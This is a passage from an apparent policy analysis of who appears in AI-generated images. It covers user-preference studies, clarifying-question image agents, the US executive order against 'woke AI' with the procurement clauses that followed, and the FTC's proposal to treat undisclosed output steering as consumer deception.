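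But a rule against showing disabled people as unhappy would have blocked images that some disabled users wanted. In a follow-up interview, a woman with post-traumatic stress disorder kept making new pictures until one showed the anger and stress she knew from experience. The AI warned her that the picture might invite pity, and she disagreed.

Developers can handle such disagreements by letting an organization speak for its members. Thieme and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, worked for three months with three groups in Kenya and the United States that represent blind people or people with dwarfism. They paid each group to collect 400 images and define what a good picture of its members looks like. An organization already has ways to settle arguments among its members, and a group in Kenya can reach different answers from one in the United States. But its leaders may not represent everyone,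 and a developer would need agreements with many organizations.

### What mix ordinary users prefer

The most direct evidence on users supports matching real-world statistics, at least for sex. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, surveyed 719 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated the share of men or women among CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists, along with nine unrelated figures included to hide the study's purpose. For one of the six groups, each participant then chose the mix they found appropriate from 11 pictures, each showing ten people, with anywhere from no women to ten.

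In every group, the average choice was far from an even split and close to the participants' own estimate of reality. The pattern held for men and women, and for people with more and less sexist attitudes. However, the average can be close to the estimate even when some participants want an even split. For example, if everyone thought two CEOs in ten were women, and 80% chose a picture with two women while 20% chose one with five, the average would be 2.6.

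Participants also chose what they believed to be true, which may differ from the official figures. If users overestimate how many CEOs are women, a generator that matches the official figures will look biased to them.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*, also found that fewer than 5% of participants wanted pictures that reverse the usual pattern. Most wanted pictures that matched society or were more balanced than society, so these findings are more compatible with equal shares than those of Richter and colleagues.

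Sim and colleagues also tested whether the pictures affect people, in three experiments with 1,881 participants in total. Most participants saw four pictures for each of 12 occupations, such as physicist and nurse. Depending on the group, all or most of the pictures fit the stereotype, half did, or none did. Participants then did a timed sorting task that measures how readily they associate men with brilliance. Compared with pictures of objects, stereotyped pictures didn't strengthen the association and balanced ones didn't weaken it. Only the fully reversed pictures, which almost nobody wanted, weakened it.

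This is evidence against the idea that seeing stereotyped pictures for a few minutes makes people more biased, but we can infer little from it about the effect of seeing them for years. The researchers measured the effect immediately, so the benefit of the reversed pictures may also fade. Balanced pictures did better in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), where they reduced bias in viewers' answers. Those experiments used survey questions instead of a timed task, which may explain the difference.

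Much less is known about race, party and country. No published survey seems to have asked Democrats and Republicans which racial mix they want in pictures of "a doctor". *GLEaN* (2026) recorded the race and party of its 291 American participants, but it tested whether they could understand a model's bias, not what they wanted the model to draw. *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) found that people in different places disagreed about how well pictures represented a region and how appealing they were. According to Thieme and colleagues, earlier research found that raters from outside a region tended to prefer exaggerated, stereotypical pictures of it. A company that asked only Americans to rate its pictures of Lagos could therefore make them more stereotypical.

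To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points between the parties, such as 50% against 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 people from each party for every comparison. Richter and colleagues had about 120 people per group, probably including about 35 Republicans. Researchers should also vary the purpose of the picture, which may change the mix people want. They should ask about diversity and preference separately, as in the rating test in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), because people can recognize a picture as more diverse without liking it more.

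### Asking the user instead

If users want different things, a developer could let them choose. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind system that asks the user questions before it generates an image. A language model lists what the picture will probably contain, including things the user didn't mention. It gives each detail a set of possible values with probabilities, and an importance score. The user can edit this list, called a belief graph, or answer a question about it. The system then rewrites the prompt, updates the list and asks another question.

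In the simplest version, the system scores each detail by multiplying its importance by its uncertainty, then asks about the detail with the highest score. It measures uncertainty with entropy, which OpenAI used to measure the variety of its pictures. Suppose that, for "a doctor", the system gives sex an importance of 0.8 and considers men and women equally likely. The entropy is 1 and the score is 0.8, so the system will probably ask about the doctor's sex. If it is 95% sure that the doctor is a man, the entropy falls to 0.29 and the score to 0.23, and it could first ask whether the background is a ward or an office. These numbers are invented, but the problem they illustrate is real. The more strongly the system assumes that doctors are men, the less likely it is to ask.

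Hahn and colleagues tested three versions with a simulated user, a language model that had a target picture in mind and answered up to 15 questions about it. Software then scored how well the result matched a full description of the target. Human raters also ranked four pictures by how close their content was to the target, one from each version and one made without questions:

| Test set | Match without questions | Match with the best version | How often raters ranked the picture made without questions first |
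|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Captions | 0.298 | 0.775 | 18.4% |
| ImageInWords | 0.371 | 0.662 | 21.5% |
| DesignBench | 0.353 | 0.955 | 12.7% |

The software scores improved greatly, but the human rankings are weaker evidence of improvement. The researchers report that raters preferred one of their three versions to the one ordinary picture in more than 80% of cases, but choosing at random among the four would have given 75%. The advantage was clearer when raters judged style.

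The version with the best software scores chose its questions using the conversation so far and general principles for asking good questions, not the editable list. The list may still help by showing users what the system has assumed, and correcting one entry takes less effort than answering a series of questions. But it shows what the language model is likely to put in the prompt, not what the image model would draw. The list could give a doctor an even chance of being a woman while the image model drew men nearly every time the prompt didn't specify the doctor's sex.

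Hahn and colleagues surveyed 143 people who used image generators at least monthly. Sixty percent had been frustrated by a system's incorrect assumptions at least occasionally, and 91% thought clarifying questions could help. That 91% includes 31.5% who chose only "could help". The survey asked about proposed features, not ones people had used for months. The paper's experiments didn't examine sex or race.

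*Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025) describes a later tool that lets users specify how varied a whole set of pictures should be and check the result. This suits demographic choices better than editing one picture at a time.

A saved preference would take even less effort. A user could tell the system once to vary people's sex and race, or to match the local workforce, and it would apply that choice to every later request. But people may forget what they saved. A teacher who chose workforce statistics for a lesson on employment might later get mostly male engineers for a poster meant to interest girls in engineering.

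### The limits of user choice

People often keep the settings they start with. Studies of pension plans have found that many employees stay with whatever their employer selected, even when changing it is easy. If nine in ten users of OpenAI's tools never opened a diversity setting, and they made as many images per person as other users, the company's default would still apply to about 2.7 billion of the 3 billion images made each week. A setting is worth having for the people who care most, but the company must still choose a default.

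Asking users questions avoids this problem only if they answer. Some scores in Hahn and colleagues' tests stopped improving after about ten questions, and few people who need a picture of a doctor for a slide would answer even five. The wording of the questions can also bring the default back, because the system may offer the answers it rates as most likely.

Choosing well also takes knowledge that users may lack. One participant in the interviews by Mack and colleagues once had a blind client, who explained that she put a finger inside a glass to feel when it was full. The technique is real, but five failed attempts to get a picture of it led the participant to conclude that "maybe it's not a thing".

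Even when a user makes a well-informed choice, the people the picture represents have no say in it. A school flyer showing a miserable-looking "person with epilepsy" may affect how pupils see a classmate who has the condition. This gives people with epilepsy a reasonable claim to influence the default, despite the usual objection that a generated person doesn't exist and so nobody has been misrepresented. Their claim is weaker when a user explicitly asks for a person in distress, perhaps for a leaflet on how to help during a seizure.

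Users and the people depicted sometimes want much the same thing. The users Richter and colleagues surveyed wanted images to match real statistics on sex. Applying the same rule to disability would also reduce the overuse of wheelchairs, one of the main complaints in Mack's focus groups, because most disabled people don't use them. For CEOs, the two groups' wishes can conflict, because accurate images would include few women.

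## The US order against "woke AI" and its purchasing rules

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on July 23. It sets political conditions on the large language models that federal agencies may buy. These models mainly produce text, but two of the three failures Trump cited as reasons for the order involved images.

### The failures behind the order

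The order's first example is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. This clearly refers to Google's Gemini in February 2024. Trump blamed training that put DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) ahead of accuracy. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the fault was probably in the instructions used with the image model, not in its training.

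In the second example, "another AI model" refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. Trump didn't name the model or a source. This closely matches a test of Gemini that Fox News Digital reported in February 2024, in which the chatbot hesitated to show pictures celebrating white people's achievements but more readily showed them for Black people. Trump's third example, a written answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse, also resembles a Gemini reply that circulated that month.

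So all three failures probably came from one product within a few weeks, 17 months before the order. Trump could have made a broader case by citing Meta and Adobe, whose image generators produced similar historical errors.

The order also says that DEI in AI includes suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", incorporating concepts such as critical race theory and unconscious bias, and discriminating by race or sex. The second item covers most diversity interventions. Read literally, it also covers steering in other directions, such as changing pictures of nurses to match the workforce. But this description is in the order's statement of purpose, not its definitions, so it can guide how officials read the binding rules but isn't itself binding.

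### What "ideological neutrality" means in the order

Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asked for those judgments or can easily see them.

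This is narrower than the everyday meaning of neutrality, because it mostly concerns what developers do on purpose. A generator that draws every nurse as a woman only because its training images did could pass, since nobody encoded a judgment, but it could fail if its developer corrected the skew. The truth-seeking requirement probably wouldn't apply to the skew either, since someone who types "a nurse" wants a picture, not information about the profession.

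### How the rules reach image tools

The order defines a large language model as one that generates "natural-language responses to user prompts". A separate image model like DALL-E 3 doesn't fit this definition because it responds with a picture. But in ChatGPT, a language model wrote DALL-E 3's prompts, so any word it added, such as "diverse", was the language model's output. OpenAI's later design is harder to classify because the same model answers questions and draws pictures. An agency that buys it is buying a language model, but the order doesn't specify whether a picture counts as one of the model's "responses".

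The White House's Office of Management and Budget had to turn the order into instructions for agencies, which its director issued on December 11, 2025, in memorandum M-26-04 (Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). One sentence near the end of an appendix covers image tools. Agencies that buy tools for "image, voice, or multimodal generation" must, "where practicable", use the guidance to inform the documentation they require.

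This rule covers documents, not the pictures themselves, and an agency can skip even the documents if getting them isn't practicable. An agency may apply the full requirements to an image model but doesn't have to. The law firm Crowell, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), called this flexibility "notable", given that Trump had specifically criticized pictures.

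### Judgments the user can see

The exception allows ideological judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". For example, someone who types "a diverse group of nurses" has prompted whatever judgment the word "diverse" contains.

Trump didn't define "readily accessible", but elsewhere in the order he referred to a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". He told the budget office to let vendors meet that requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. So a developer can apparently build in a judgment the administration considers ideological, as long as it does so openly.

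It is less clear who must be able to see the judgment. The end user is the employee who types the request, but the documents go to the officials who negotiate the contract. A system prompt in a contracting officer's files isn't readily accessible to a press officer making a poster. The safest design would show the rewritten prompt next to each picture. A vendor would prefer to publish its instructions on a website, which costs less but reaches only the users who look for them.

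### What vendors must supply

Vought set two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, an agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model card, system card or data card, which typically summarizes training, risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

At the enhanced level, the agency can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller made to the model. It can ask whether the developer trained the model abroad or adapted it to foreign rules. Vought suggested that agencies might want this information for models the public will use, but told them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

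Agencies see system prompts only at the enhanced level, so one that stopped at the minimum might never see an instruction to diversify the people in images. The system card might not help either, since OpenAI's cards for its 2026 image generators include no figures on who appears by default. Bias tests would reveal more. Vought gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics, and an agency could similarly compare the images produced by the prompts "a white family" and "a Black family".

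The contract requirements applied immediately to new purchases of language models. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. They were also supposed to add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. The requirements don't cover national security systems, models under free open-source licenses, or AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.

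If a system produces a bad output, the vendor first gets a reasonable time to fix the problem. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and Trump's order then requires the agency to charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system. To make termination easier to defend, Vought told agencies to describe the relevant requirements as "material", meaning that the vendor's eligibility and payment depend on them. The order has no expiry date, but the memo expires on December 11, 2027, two years after its issue, unless the budget director decides otherwise.

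### A picture of a nurse

Suppose a federal hospital buys an image tool for recruitment posters. The tool's image model draws nearly every nurse as a white woman, so the developer has instructed a language model to vary people's sex and race when it rewrites users' prompts. An employee types "a nurse", and the image model receives "a South Asian male nurse". The developer keeps the instruction secret in one version of the tool, and in the other it publishes the instruction and shows the rewritten prompt with the picture.

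The outcome depends on how the agency reads the order and the memo:

| Reading | Secret instruction | Published instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The principles don't bind image tools | Allowed, though the agency may ask for documents | Allowed |
| They do, but varying nurses isn't an ideological judgment | Allowed | Allowed |
| It is an ideological judgment, and disclosure makes it acceptable | Violation | Allowed |
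| It is manipulation in favor of DEI, and disclosure makes no difference | Violation | Violation |

The vendor would probably start with the first reading. The agency could answer that the tool contains a language model and that Vought requires information about language models built into other products. But if every image tool containing a language model had to meet the full requirements, the separate rule for image tools would cover very little. So the vendor has a good argument unless the contract extends the principles to pictures.

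On the second reading, the vendor would argue that a picture of a male nurse conveys no opinion, and that it varies the pictures because it doesn't know what kind of nurse the hospital wants. But the order's description of DEI includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation", which easily covers changing the sex and race of nurses. Vought's memo leaves out the words "such as DEI" when it restates the neutrality principle. That might help the vendor a little, but a memo can't change the order it implements.

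The last two readings differ because the exception for visible judgments applies only to the second sentence of the principle. A strict official could accept that the published instruction satisfies that sentence and still find that it breaks the first, which has no exception. The more lenient reading seems better, because Trump's direction to accept disclosure would have little purpose if disclosed judgments remained forbidden, and because "manipulate" often implies that something is hidden.

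Publishing the instruction would help much less if the employee had asked for an image of the Founding Fathers. The truth-seeking principle has no exception for disclosed errors. If the principles apply and the request counts as a request for factual information, a tool that openly changed the Founders' race would still violate that principle.

### What agencies have done

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, at first went further than the order. Its draft contract clause of March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have covered any AI system, including image generators. It named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an ideological dogma and left out the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can see. Even the hospital's published instruction would have been hard to defend, although contractors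 had to make only "commercial efforts" to comply. The draft also let GSA test systems with benchmarks it didn't have to disclose.

The Energy Department's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated May 8, includes a contract clause that covers AI systems as well as language models. Default responses must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. The letter's definitions repeat the order's exception for readily accessible judgments, but the clause that binds contractors omits it. A vendor that relied on publishing its instructions might therefore have a weaker defense at the Energy Department than under the order.

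The Energy Department also requires contractors to test for "ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias" and to correct serious cases at their own expense. A tool that drew nearly every nurse as a white woman might fail the demographic test. If the vendor then varied the nurses' race and sex, an official could object that this promoted a viewpoint. The department set no demographic target, so a vendor would be wise to agree on one in advance. If a vendor doesn't fix a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future bids or end the contract. The letter doesn't cover the management and operating contracts under which contractors run most of the national laboratories.

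GSA revised its draft in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explained that the new version covered only language models and no longer named DEI. But it was stricter in one way, because contractors now had to "ensure" compliance rather than just make commercial efforts to comply. It also listed ways bias might enter, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

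The final clause dropped most of this. GSA issued it around the end of September as a deviation from its regulations, which let the agency use it before formal rulemaking, and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the ban on partisan or ideological judgments is gone. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause also shortens the order's phrase "historical accuracy" to "accuracy", which removes the wording that best fit the Founding Fathers pictures.

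GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. It capped a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), covered products include chatbots and other products with language models as a "material feature". A chatbot that also generates images of people could easily qualify, but a standalone image model probably wouldn't.

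The Pentagon followed with a memo on October 20. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and gives purchasing staff templates for contracts and requests to vendors. Military departments can adapt the wording to each purchase, so two departments could set different requirements for the same product.

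No agency appears to have publicly found a vendor in breach of the principles. This is weak evidence that vendors comply, because many of the clauses are new and the parties can settle problems quietly during the time allowed for corrections. In early 2026, the government told agencies to stop using the AI company Anthropic's models, a break that Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes as "very public". That dispute was over permitted uses of the models, not their neutrality.

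### The case for the rules and the objections

Trump argues that Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, so biases built into it can mislead them. He wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but has an "obligation" not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This argument is convincing for historical pictures. A federal museum making a display about the Declaration of Independence needs to show the right people, and a generator that can't draw them is a poor purchase regardless of any political bias. The argument is less convincing for the prompt "a nurse", because a picture of a man is also accurate.

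Lawyers have objected most to the vague terms. Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University welcomed the shorter GSA clause and said the changes showed how "unworkable" the original requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. An official could use the phrase to exclude a vendor whose views the government dislikes.

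Vague contract terms create legal risk for vendors. Crowell warned that a vendor that fails to meet a material requirement could face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalizes contractors for false claims for payment. A cautious vendor might remove anything that looks like DEI, including useful tests. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* pointed out that, under the March draft, the government could treat a company's tests for demographic bias as prohibited ideology, even though state laws increasingly require such tests. OpenAI stopped publishing its figures on sex and race in 2026, after the order, but it hasn't given a reason, and the timing alone doesn't show that the order was the cause.

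The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) raised a more practical objection, that contractors who resell or build on other companies' models generally can't guarantee those models' neutrality because they don't control them. The coalition asked GSA not to hold these contractors liable when a developer refuses to cooperate. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's AI does, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The objection seems fair for an image tool, since a reseller may have no way to find out why its images of nurses changed. GSA partly accepted the objection by requiring contractors to use "best efforts" in vetting their AI subcontractors.

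Critics can also argue that the order imposes a political test while calling it neutrality. American conservatives associate every ideology Trump named with the left. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the order was mainly aimed at DEI, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The neutrality principle would also forbid a developer from depicting every nurse as a white woman out of political conviction, but Trump gave no example of that kind.

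The later documents are more even-handed. Vought's restatement of the principle and the final GSA clause don't name DEI, and Axios found that the memo reads more like ordinary guidance for high-risk contracts. Enforcement could still be unequal because officials who answer to the president decide which content counts as ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Will that the final clause offers "less opportunity for political weaponization" than the drafts, but that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly. A later president could also apply the same wording to different ideas.

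The rules may also affect people who never deal with the government. Crowell noted that the US government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so its conditions can change how companies develop their products. The effect on other users depends partly on how a developer makes its images more diverse. If it uses the system prompt to vary pictures of nurses, for example, it can easily give federal users a different prompt and leave everyone else's pictures unchanged. If it has trained the model on more diverse examples, as OpenAI planned to do in 2025, it would need to make a separate model for the government or change the model for everyone. The order's phrase "developed in accordance with" suggests that agencies should examine training too, although GSA's March draft proposed testing systems only as set up for government users.

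The administration's best reply is that a government may choose what it buys. Companies have no right to a federal contract, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can sell its unchanged product to others. This is a good answer when an agency sets rules for its own posters and chatbots. It doesn't make vague rules clearer, and it is weaker if the government uses its purchases to change the pictures that private customers get. Disclosure avoids much of that problem, because a company could keep varying the nurses in its images for everyone as long as it published the instruction to do so.

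## The US proposal to treat undisclosed steering as consumer deception

President Trump's purchasing rules cover only the AI that federal agencies buy. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy for AI products sold to everyone else. In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC argues that a company may be deceiving its customers if it steers an AI system toward undisclosed aims that those customers didn't request and wouldn't expect. The statement's main examples are answers to factual questions and decisions about people, but the theory could also apply to image generators, because a hidden instruction to vary the sex and race of the people shown for the prompt "a doctor" is steering too.

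### Where the proposal came from

The FTC was carrying out Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, the same day the budget office issued its purchasing memo. Trump told the agency to explain how Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, applies to AI models and overrides state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". He singled out Colorado's AI law in the order, saying it could make systems "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, as quoted by LexBlog.

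The commission, which has five seats, voted 2–0 to seek comments. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends" (FTC, 2026).

A policy statement explains to companies how an agency interprets an existing law. It creates no new duties, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes such statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance and calls it "curious" that the FTC asked for comments on one.

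### What the companies promised

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress and still uses it. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, notes that the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived.

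The FTC relies on advertising to show that companies made a representation to consumers. It argues that AI companies have claimed, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output the technology allows. Its examples include Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026).

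The most detailed criticism of this step comes from Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to January 2021. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) argues that much of the quoted language is puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary customers don't take seriously. He argues that if the FTC thinks people read a specific promise into a slogan, it should prove this company by company, with surveys or similar evidence.

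Companies advertising image tools often promise even less about who will appear in the images. For example, Google offered "wide-ranging visuals", which did not promise historical accuracy. The FTC would have a stronger case for deception if a company advertised that its tool follows the user's instructions exactly.

OpenAI's 2022 claim that DALL-E 2's images now reflected the world's population more accurately would also need a reasonable basis, as advertisers' factual claims must have one. Ordinary advertising law therefore covers some statements about steering, without any theory about what the whole industry has implied.

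### What a reasonable user expects

TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, quotes the FTC as saying that "truth and accuracy are in many cases implicit objectives" when consumers use AI. The agency cites a report that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows that people rely on AI, but not what they think developers train their systems to do. The FTC also concedes that AI systems usually pursue several aims at once, often as consumers would expect, and that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw".

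Deceptive steering is easy to identify when a user asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers. The user expects them to look like the historical figures, and anyone can compare the result with portraits. If a hidden instruction changes their race, the picture is wrong for a reason the user can't see. The case is just as clear if a user asks for an old white man and a hidden instruction makes the system draw a young Black woman, because the system hasn't drawn what the user asked for.

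A request for "a doctor" has no single accurate answer, since a picture of a woman and a picture of a man are both correct. Sayyed argues that accuracy is a meaningful standard for factual questions, but that creative requests can have many defensible answers. He wants the FTC to limit its theory to things it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint. Under that limit, a company could freely vary how it depicts "a doctor", but might be liable for secretly altering a request for "a white male doctor".

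The FTC could answer that a set of pictures can be inaccurate even if no single one is. A user who makes 20 pictures of doctors may assume that the set roughly resembles the profession. Richter and colleagues found a preference for realistic proportions, which gives this some support. But they asked which mix people found appropriate, and a deception case would need evidence of what people assume the company is doing.

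Making a set of images accurate would also sometimes require steering. Stable Diffusion drew far too few female judges, so a developer that added women until their share matched the profession would make the pictures more accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center makes a similar objection about AI in general, accusing the FTC of treating any attempt to correct bias as a loss of accuracy. That overstates the proposal, which concerns undisclosed steering away from what users want, but the example of the judges shows why the FTC can't assume that a correction is a distortion. If accuracy is judged across a set, matching the workforce would be the safest target for a developer, and equal shares would be riskier.

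### Whether the difference matters to the user

The FTC can presume that an advertiser's express claims are material, along with claims about central features such as performance or safety. It can't presume this for some implied claims, and in its 1983 policy it promised "special caution" in those cases. Sayyed argues that the new proposal instead presumes materiality for the whole industry.

Whether undisclosed steering of pictures misleads users depends largely on how much it changes them. If a generator matched the American medical profession, about eight of every 20 doctors it showed would be women. If it showed equal numbers of men and women, ten would be. Few users would notice that difference, let alone act on it. For orthopedic surgeons, the number of women would rise from one or two in 20 to ten. That could mislead someone illustrating an article about the specialty, but someone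 decorating a clinic's website might not care.

Users can also inspect a picture before they use it. Under the 1983 policy, the FTC will examine a practice closely before suing over a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because sellers of such products have good reason not to deceive repeat customers. Almost anyone can see that a picture of an Asian Founding Father is historically inaccurate, so the pictures that caused the Gemini scandal probably misled very few people. The FTC would have a stronger case if the error were subtler and users believed it.

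### Honest errors

The FTC's proposal excludes hallucinations, meaning wrong outputs caused by the limits of the technology, but a company could still break the law by misstating how often they happen. According to Sayyed, a footnote also exempts restrictions imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

Gemini's historical pictures are hard to classify under this distinction. Google tuned the system on purpose, but it could call the pictures of Black and Asian German soldiers an honest error because it hadn't meant the tuning to apply to history. The FTC could reply that a hidden design choice caused the pictures and that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception, a rule Sayyed considers well settled. The FTC seems to have the better argument, because the same image model reportedly drew history correctly in ImageFX.

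Applied to pictures, the theory would probably give these results:

| What happens without the user's knowledge | Likely result under the FTC's theory |
|---|---|
| Nearly all judges are men because of the training images | Outside the policy, because nobody steered the system |
| A diversity instruction changes the Founding Fathers' race | A strong case on expectations |
| A diversity instruction overrides "an old white man" | A strong case, because the user stated the trait |
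| A diversity instruction varies "a doctor" | A weak case without evidence that users expect another mix |
| An instruction makes every doctor a man | A stronger case, if the FTC applies its theory evenly |

### What notice would be enough

The FTC doesn't propose to ban any way of choosing who appears in generated images. A company may be able to avoid deception by making clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that the notice would have to be conspicuous and persistent, and that boilerplate is unlikely to be enough. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) says that a notice may fail if it is buried in the terms of service, or if it is given only once and later marketing obscures it.

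Disclosure in a system card would probably fail too. OpenAI disclosed its diversity choice in DALL-E 3's card, but someone typing "a doctor" into ChatGPT had no reason to read it. System cards help researchers and journalists, who may eventually change what the public expects, but the FTC considers the impression ordinary users get from the product.

A line next to the picture would work much better. It could read "You didn't specify the doctor's sex or race, so the system varied them" and link to the rewritten prompt. Arnold & Porter points out that companies still don't know where such notices must appear or how often they must repeat them. If a request for "a doctor" creates no expectation about sex or race, the company wouldn't legally need the notice, though users might still appreciate it.

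Sayyed argues that the Constitution allows the government to require factual and uncontroversial disclosures from businesses, but not to make a company adopt the government's contested description of its choices. "The system varies people's sex and race" is a factual statement, while "The system puts ideology ahead of your request" is an accusation that a company could reasonably deny if it didn't know what kind of doctor the user wanted pictured.

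### The dispute over Colorado's law

The FTC also argues that Section 5 can override state law. Congress didn't write this into the FTC Act, so the agency relies on implied preemption, the doctrine that a federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC as saying that a state law requiring a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

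The proposal's main example is Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including unequal effects on protected groups. The FTC is concerned that a company might quietly alter accurate outputs to avoid liability while still advertising accuracy. It says obeying a state law would be no defense.

But Colorado had already replaced that law by the time the FTC published its proposal. The new version, signed on May 14, 2026, covers only automated systems used for "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes it as a lighter framework focused on disclosure.

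The FTC replied in a footnote that the new law "poses many of the same concerns", because AI companies could still be liable for discrimination that results from customers' use of their products. This argument is weaker than the FTC's argument against the original law, because the threat of liability may lead companies to change their outputs but doesn't order them to deceive anyone.

The FTC's own rule on disclosure weakens the argument further. Sayyed points out that a company could satisfy both governments by adjusting its system to comply with Colorado law and telling users that it had done so. The FTC might still argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5 by encouraging changes that are hard to explain to users. Courts would decide that question, and Sayyed expects them to give limited weight to the opinion of an agency that hasn't gone through formal rulemaking.

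The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) goes further and rejects the idea that obeying such laws is deceptive. It argues that states passed them to protect people from harm caused by AI and that the FTC has no authority to preempt them. EPIC is right that obeying a law isn't deceptive in itself, but a company could still deceive people about how it complies, for example by advertising that it never adjusts its outputs.

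For image generators, this dispute matters less than the deception theory. Colorado's revised law covers decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. A picture of a doctor doesn't determine whether anyone gets a job or a loan, so a developer could rarely cite that law as its reason for a hidden instruction to vary the people in its pictures.

### Free speech and the power of the agency

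CyberScoop reported that the proposal drew opposition from "all sides of the political spectrum". In a joint comment (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) challenged it on free-speech grounds, questioned the FTC's authority and argued that no stage of training is neutral. Writing for EFF in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) said that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

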